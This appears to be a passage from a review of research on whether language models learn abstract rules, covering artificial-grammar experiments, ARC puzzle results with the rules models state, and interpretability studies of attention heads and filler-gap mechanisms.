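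| Learner | Five of nine nouns take -ka | Three of nine nouns take -ka |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 65.0 | 51.7 |
| Children | 91.7 | 16.9 |
| o3-mini | 75.6 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o | 41.7 | 5.0 |

The nouns that took -ka were the common ones, so -ka made up 75.5% of all plurals in the first version and 59.2% in the second. On average, o3-mini used -ka at rates very close to these token shares, while GPT-4o, like the children, reacted strongly to the number of different nouns. But some runs of o3-mini used -ka for everything and others almost never used it. Some adults also went to one of these extremes. When asked afterwards, o3-mini correctly named -ka as the regular ending in 17 of 30 runs, and GPT-4o never did.

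The other experiment suggested that o3-mini is not the better rule learner. Each sentence had two phrases, and each phrase had a short marker followed by a word from that marker's list. "Alt" goes with words like "deech" and "erd" with words like "hift", so "alt deech erd hift" is correct and "alt hift erd deech" is not. After seeing 24 correct sentences, the models judged 96 new ones. People quickly learned that markers come first, but had more trouble learning which words go with which marker.

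o3-mini rejected nearly everything. In many runs it explained that it couldn't find a general rule and was comparing each sentence with the ones it had read. This is an extreme form of exemplar learning, in which only an exact match counts. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the correct sentences and none of the wrong ones. It could say which words were markers, but not which words went with which marker, although it had rejected every sentence that paired them wrongly. It may have known more than it could state. Or it may have been suspicious of unfamiliar sentences in general, since it also rejected about 40% of the correct ones.

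Ma and Xu ran o3-mini at its lowest reasoning effort, so their result is weak evidence of what extended reasoning can do. But it shows that a model trained to reason may respond to a new grammar by checking stored sentences.

### Grid puzzles and the rules behind the answers

In most tests of abstract reasoning, only the answer counts, whereas Olympiad juries read explanations. The best known such test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to find the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Models usually receive the grids as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour.

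ConceptARC is a simpler relative with 480 puzzles, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". According to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), GPT-4 solved 25% of them and people 91%. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave the puzzles to three reasoning models and asked for the rule along with the grid. (The paper first appeared as *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*)

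They sorted each rule into one of three classes: the intended rule, an unintended rule that still fits all the examples, or a wrong rule that doesn't. In one puzzle, the intended answer is the colour in the middle of a strip. Claude Sonnet 4 instead wrote a rule that finds the least frequent numbers, sorts them and returns the second smallest. Two invented strips show when that works:

| Strip, as colour numbers | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
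|---|---|---|
| 2 5 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 2 7 | 2 | 5 |

On the actual puzzle, both rules gave the correct grid. The numbers are only labels for colours, so a rule that sorts them depends on a surface feature of the text.

These are the percentages of puzzles with a correct grid on the first try, when the models could also write and run Python code, and the share of those correct grids that came with an unintended or wrong rule:

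| Solver | Correct grids, text | Correct grids, images | Correct text grids without the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 29.2 | about 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 5.8 | about 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 6.9 | about 19 |
| People | not tested | 73.0 | about 7 |

(The people did the puzzles as images, so their 7% refers to those. The older figure of 91% probably allowed more than one attempt.)

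So o3 matched people on the answers but found the intended rule less often. The size of the gap is uncertain because, for about 19% of people's correct grids, the rule was missing or too unclear for Beger and colleagues to classify. It is unlikely that all of those people used unintended rules, but if they did, the human share of correct grids with unintended rules would rise from 7% to about 26%, nearly the same as o3's 27%.

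People also saw pictures while the models read numbers, and people shown only a table of numbers might well start sorting them too. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They dispute the claim that a high score on the text version shows humanlike abstraction, and their argument doesn't depend on what people would do with numbers.

When the puzzles were presented as images, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. The figures were 40.0% and 29.2% of puzzles for o3, and 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini. Among other errors, the models often misjudged the size of the grid. Accuracy alone would understate how well these models find rules from images and overstate how well they find them from text.

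### Is the stated rule the one the model used?

A model could solve a puzzle using a different rule from the one it states. Beger and colleagues compared the models' stated rules with their output grids, and found that the grid followed from the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases they examined.

The check works best when the grid is wrong. In a puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini's rule removed the first two shapes after sorting them by size and then by colour number, and its grid was wrong. If such a rule predicts the same wrong grid that the model produced, the model very probably used the rule. The check is weakest for correct grids, which are the ones that matter for the 27%. On the strip 2 5 7, taking the middle colour and taking the middle number after sorting both give 5, so the answer fits either rule. A follow-up grid like 5 2 7, where the two rules give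 different answers, would be a much better test.

The rules also varied between runs. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same class every time in only about 55% of cases, although the overall rates hardly changed. The 27% is therefore the rate at which a model produces unintended rules, not the share of puzzles it always misunderstands. Four people who independently classified the same rules agreed about 85% of the time.

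Reading explanations by hand is slow, and automating it has had mixed success. Khouja and colleagues tried using language models to find mistakes in reasoning about olympiad puzzles, but gave up because the models missed real errors and reported false ones. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC contests, describes a more structured approach in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Its staff wrote out the correct strategy for each game, and AI coding agents compared the tested models' recorded reasoning with it.

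### ARC-AGI scores in late 2026

ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, has two successors. ARC-AGI-2 has harder grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, in which the solver has to discover by acting what the rules and the goal are. These scores, in per cent, come from ARC Prize's *Results* and, for Opus 5, from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026):

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
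|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 89.0 | 61.3 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |

Reasoning models have progressed very fast. At the end of 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize (2025) had verified scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, at $2.20 per puzzle. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model scored below 1%. Running the models can still be expensive. R&D World reports that one full run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,098, and a run with OpenAI's own system for managing the model's context cost $18,817.

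The set-up affects the scores as well as the cost. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after every move. OpenAI reported that the model beat Opus 5 when it could keep its reasoning. A low score can therefore mean that the model found the rule but the test discarded the reasoning that contained it.

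A score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 shows that a model nearly always finds some rule that gives the right grid, but not that the rule is the intended one. Beger and colleagues report preliminary signs that models also depend on the usual colour numbers in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but they tested no models from late 2026. Renumbering the colours at random would be an easy way to test this. Much like respelling a language or reordering an alphabet, it leaves the puzzle unchanged, but a model that had been sorting the numbers would start to make mistakes.

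ARC-AGI-3 gives somewhat better evidence, because a model that has the wrong idea about a game usually wastes moves, as would one that won by trial and error. In the run with OpenAI's context system, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of the levels it completed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that has worked out a game plays it about as efficiently as people do. But an efficient model may still be following an unintended rule that fits every level.

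## What is found inside the models

Adding test items doesn't always expose an unintended rule, because a rich enough set of cues can give the same answers as the intended rule. Researchers can instead look for the rule in a model's internal numbers, but they need open models to do this. The large models they have examined date from 2025 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model.

### Equal scores from different mechanisms

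Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, created this problem on purpose. They trained small transformers on sequences that follow one of two patterns, ABA or ABB. The model reads one complete example and the first two items of another, and supplies the missing item. After "dog lamp dog, cat spoon", the answer is "cat". After "dog lamp lamp, cat spoon", it is "spoon". (The real items were arbitrary tokens.)

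For some models, any token could fill either place during training. For others, half of the tokens appeared only as A and half only as B, as if A were always an animal and B always an object. These models could identify the pattern from the third token alone, since an animal there meant ABA and an object meant ABB. Both groups scored close to 100% on new sequences like those they had trained on.

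To compare them internally, Li and Webb averaged each model's internal state at the third word over many ABA sequences, and again over many ABB sequences. Then they changed that state in a new ABA sequence:

new state = old state − ABA average + ABB average

If the model represents the pattern separately from the words, its answer should change from "cat" to "spoon". The answer changed in 98% of trials for models trained with free tokens and almost never for models trained with fixed tokens.

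A better behavioural test would have identified some of the second group. When Li and Webb reversed the tokens' places, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed if they had trained on fixed places, while models with larger vocabularies passed. But a model could still pass this test by using a surface cue, for example by picking whichever of the last two words was the same kind of thing as the third word, without noticing any repetition.

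A failed intervention is ambiguous too, because a model might store the pattern elsewhere or in a different form for each word. With 100 tokens and no fixed places, models solved new sequences, but the intervention changed only 5% of their answers. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised that share to 95%, and training much longer on two patterns also raised it sharply.

The type of network mattered less. A plain network without attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate words to one another, also reached 100% when trained on varied data.

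### Reading information out and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether the subject is plural, from a model's internal vectors. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) introduced ten probing tasks for sentence vectors in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but the model may not use it. BERT, for example, seemed not to use the information it had about subjects and objects when it judged entailment.

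A probe may also succeed by using simpler cues. *'Layer su Layer'* (2026) probes models of the BERT family for the meanings of Italian phrases like "giorno dopo giorno" ("day after day"). Word vectors that don't change with context were already a strong baseline, so much of the probe's success could come from the particular words in the phrases.

An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. In activation patching, the tester runs a model on two inputs that differ in one property, copies an internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as predicted:

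| Input | Likely next word |
|---|---|
| I know that the man liked | him |
| I know who the man liked | (full stop) |

If the copied state carries the information that "who" is the object of "liked", the first sentence should now end after "liked". A common measure of the effect is the change in log odds:

effect = log [P(him) / P(full stop)] before − log [P(him) / P(full stop)] after

Suppose "him" is 20 times as probable as the full stop before the change, and the full stop is 20 times as probable as "him" after it. With natural logarithms, the effect is log 20 + log 20, or about 6.

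### Five numbers per sentence

Merlo and colleagues used a kind of probe to ask whether Electra's sentence vectors contain the phrases and roles that a BLM depends on. They trained a network to compress each vector of 768 numbers to five, and then to expand the five into a full-length vector again. The result had to be closer to a sentence with the same pattern of phrases than to sentences with other patterns. These are the F1 scores:

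| Puzzles | English | French | Italian | Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.917 | 0.896 |
| Change of state ("break") | 0.909 | | 0.960 | |
| Object drop ("eat") | 0.951 | | 0.975 | |
| Spray/load, two directions | 0.951 and 0.952 | | | |

To see what the five numbers stood for, Merlo and colleagues changed one at a time, trying ten values across its range. In French agreement sentences, changing one number made the network confuse patterns that differed only in whether the last noun before the verb was singular or plural. Changing either of two others made it confuse singular and plural subjects. In the English sentences with verbs like "break", low values of one number made the network mistake agent subjects for theme subjects, and high values did the reverse. Another number separated "by the witch" from phrases like "within seconds".

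This is weaker evidence about roles than it sounds. In the "break" puzzles, every passive sentence has a theme as its subject, and only one active sentence does. If the number encoded only whether the verb was passive, it would therefore produce much the same confusions, and Merlo and colleagues find that it also affects the distinction between active and passive.

The five numbers are also part of the new network, not Electra. Merlo and colleagues showed that one can extract the phrase patterns from Electra's vectors and that their own network then relies on the five numbers. To find out whether Electra uses roles, they would have to alter its internal states and see whether its predictions changed.

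### A solver built on the compressed sentences

Merlo and colleagues then built the compression into a puzzle solver with two levels. The lower level reduces each of the seven context sentences to five numbers, so the upper level receives 35 numbers where the simple solver received 5,376. The upper level compresses these again and produces a vector for the missing sentence. The two levels train together, and their losses are added:

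total loss = sum of the seven sentence losses + loss on the answer

The sentence loss requires each compressed sentence to remain distinguishable from the other six.

On agreement puzzles, the new solver made far fewer grammatical errors, such as a singular verb with a plural subject, than the simple one. Most of its remaining errors on these puzzles were sentences that didn't fit the sequence. It also did better on object-drop and agreement puzzles when the words varied, and made fewer errors on the "break" class. It improved less on spray/load, where errors were still concentrated in cases where the solver was trained on repeated words and tested on varied ones.

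The most common error on the "break" class was still choosing an agent as the subject, as in "The student broke". *Tracking linguistic information in transformer-based sentence embeddings through targeted sparsification* (2024), an earlier study of BLMs, points out that agreement depends mainly on structure, whereas alternations also require distinguishing similar phrases with different roles. The compression seems to have helped more with structure than with roles.

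It's also unclear why the two-level solver does better. It may benefit from explicit phrase patterns, or just from less irrelevant detail and an additional training signal. Compressing the sentences to 35 numbers without the sentence loss would help separate these explanations.

### Attention heads that track variables

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) intervened on a large pretrained model, Llama 3 70B. The task was again to complete an ABA or ABB pattern, this time after two complete examples. Llama got 95% right.

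They studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. For "dog lamp dog, cat spoon cat, tree cup", they propose three steps:

| Layers | Type of head | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Symbol abstraction | Finds that the third word of each example matches the first, and marks it as an A |
| Middle | Symbolic induction | Looks back at the ends of the two examples and predicts another A |
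| Late | Retrieval | Finds the A of the unfinished example, "tree" |

To test this, they paired examples like "dog lamp dog" and "lamp dog dog". Both end in "dog", but that final "dog" is an A in the first and a B in the second. Copying the state at the end of one example to the end of the other should therefore change the variable without changing the word. This shifted Llama's answers in the predicted direction, at the positions and in the layer order that the three steps require.

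Yang and colleagues also switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest effects, and the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they instead switched off the least involved heads in the same layers, the probability fell to zero only after nearly all of them were off. Random heads would have been a stricter control, because the least involved heads had been chosen for having the smallest effects.

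The variables aren't fully abstract, because the outputs of the first two types of head also carried some information about which words were in the prompt. The task is also simpler than a verb alternation, since A and B are just the first and second places in a group of three, and the only relation is sameness. The result shows that a language model can apply a pattern to arbitrary words, but not that it has variables for agents and themes.

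Li and Webb's small models developed only the first of the three types of head, and applied the pattern to the unfinished example in another way. Li and Webb also tried a task somewhat closer to roles, in which the model reads "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to answer "tall". When any token could be a name or a description in training, swapping the internal labels that link each name to its description changed the answer every time. When each token was always a name or always a description, the swap changed it only 44% of the time. Ordinary text is more like the second case, because people tend to be agents and things tend to be themes.

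### Concept vectors and the format of the question

If a model represents a relation such as "opposite" abstractly, the representation should be the same however the question is asked. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this with seven relations, including opposites, categories and plurals. They gave two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models open questions in English, open questions in another language and multiple-choice questions.

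The researchers selected attention heads in two ways. For the function vector, they used patching to find the heads that most affected the answer, then summed those heads' outputs. For the concept vector, they chose the heads whose outputs were most alike when prompts shared a relation, regardless of format. The two methods picked almost entirely different heads. In the four models, the two top-20 lists had 1, 0, 4 and 1 heads in common.

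Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when they came from open and multiple-choice questions. Opiełka and colleagues then added each kind of vector to Llama 3.1 70B as it read a prompt that mixed English opposites with French translations. For "salty", it originally gave 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the token that gained most from a vector for "opposite", in percentage points:

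| Questions the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open, English | sweet (+56) | sweet (+49) |
| Open, French | "su", as in French "sucré" (+31) | sweet (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | sweet (+35) |

The function vector carried both the format and the relation, while the concept vector carried mostly the relation. But the heads behind the concept vector seem to contribute little to ordinary answers. Patching didn't identify them, even between formats. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, an earlier study by the same team, found that adding a concept vector to a prompt without examples made Llama 70B apply the relation only 2% of the time, compared with 58% for a function vector. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect a relation that other heads apply, or may be a backup.

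Yang and colleagues found that their symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors (correlation 0.82). If function vectors also depend on format in the ABA task, the middle step of the proposed mechanism may vary with how a problem is presented, which would complicate the account of variables. Nobody has shown this directly, because the two teams used different tasks.

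The earlier study also looked for heads that represent "next" and "previous" across familiar lists, such as weekdays, and arbitrary sequences with a marked item. The best head's agreement with these concepts was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for relations between words. Yet Llama 70B correctly answered 98% of the questions about familiar lists and 62% of those about marked items, so it can do well without a shared representation of "next". The lack of one would help explain its trouble with altered alphabets, though the method could have missed a more complicated representation.

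The concept vector sometimes identified the right relation even when the model's answer was wrong, so a wrong answer does not prove that the model missed the relation.

### A shared mechanism for displaced words

The strongest evidence about grammar comes from filler-gap sentences like "I know who the man liked", in which a word or phrase (the filler) appears away from its usual place (the gap). "It was the boy that the man liked" has the same kind of gap in a different construction. If a model has one rule for both, an internal state copied from its processing of one sentence should work when inserted into its processing of the other.

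Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested seven such constructions on Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Instead of copying a whole state, they trained a direction a, a list of numbers of length 1, and swapped only the part of the state that lies along it:

new state = base + (a · source − a · base) × a

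A direction trained on some constructions also worked on others. In sentences with one clause, the effect was significantly larger at every position than in two controls. One used subject-verb agreement, and the other had the same possible next words but no filler. Because of the second control, the result can't come just from learning when to predict a full stop.

The transfer was incomplete. It weakened when the filler changed from a person to a thing, even within one construction, although grammars don't usually distinguish "who" from "what" here. Directions learned from one-clause sentences also transferred poorly to the middle of two-clause sentences. These results fit a shared mechanism working alongside more specific ones better than a single rule that applies regardless of which words fill it.

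Training a direction also risks finding a pattern in the examples that the model doesn't normally use. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* reports that trained directions worked much less well with new vocabulary and templates. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) includes a useful safeguard, a control with random labels.

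In the *Fine-Grained Analysis* study, plain patching, which needs no training, gave consistent results on new vocabulary. In Pythia 1B, it identified the same three attention heads across the seven filler-gap constructions. Multiplying those heads' outputs by up to 1.5 generally improved BLiMP scores on filler-gap sentences, or left them unchanged where they were already near the maximum. It also improved agreement across intervening phrases and performance on HANS, the word-overlap test. The heads may therefore help process sentence structure more generally.

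English allows "any" and "ever" after "no", after "if" and in questions, among other places. The same study found no mechanism shared across these contexts, and the components that mattered differed between them. A model can thus use several mechanisms to pass tests of what linguists often treat as one phenomenon.

Smaller training sets give a similar mixture of shared and specific mechanisms. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, studied a model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child has heard by the age of 12. They trained directions on questions ("What did the student read?") or on sentences with a fronted object ("The book, the student read") and tested each direction on both. These are the effects in log odds:

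| Direction trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on fronted objects |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Fronted objects | 7.82 | 9.79 |

The effects across constructions are large, but clearly smaller than those within a single construction. After 10 million words of training, roughly what a child of two to five has heard, the effects were only about 3, although children show some sensitivity to these dependencies at around 18 months. Desai and Nair used trained directions and took the largest effect in any layer, so the absolute sizes are probably overstated. They also acknowledge that punctuation might have affected the results.

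*Causal Drawbridges* (2026) looks at gaps inside joined verb phrases, as in "I know what the man went out and bought". Directions trained on ordinary questions worked better in these sentences the more strongly the model predicted a gap, and worked only partly when it didn't predict one. A strict rule would apply fully or not at all. But Boguraev and colleagues caution against treating graded behaviour as proof that a model has no rule, because people's use of grammar also varies and linguists haven't agreed how regular behaviour must be to count as following a rule.
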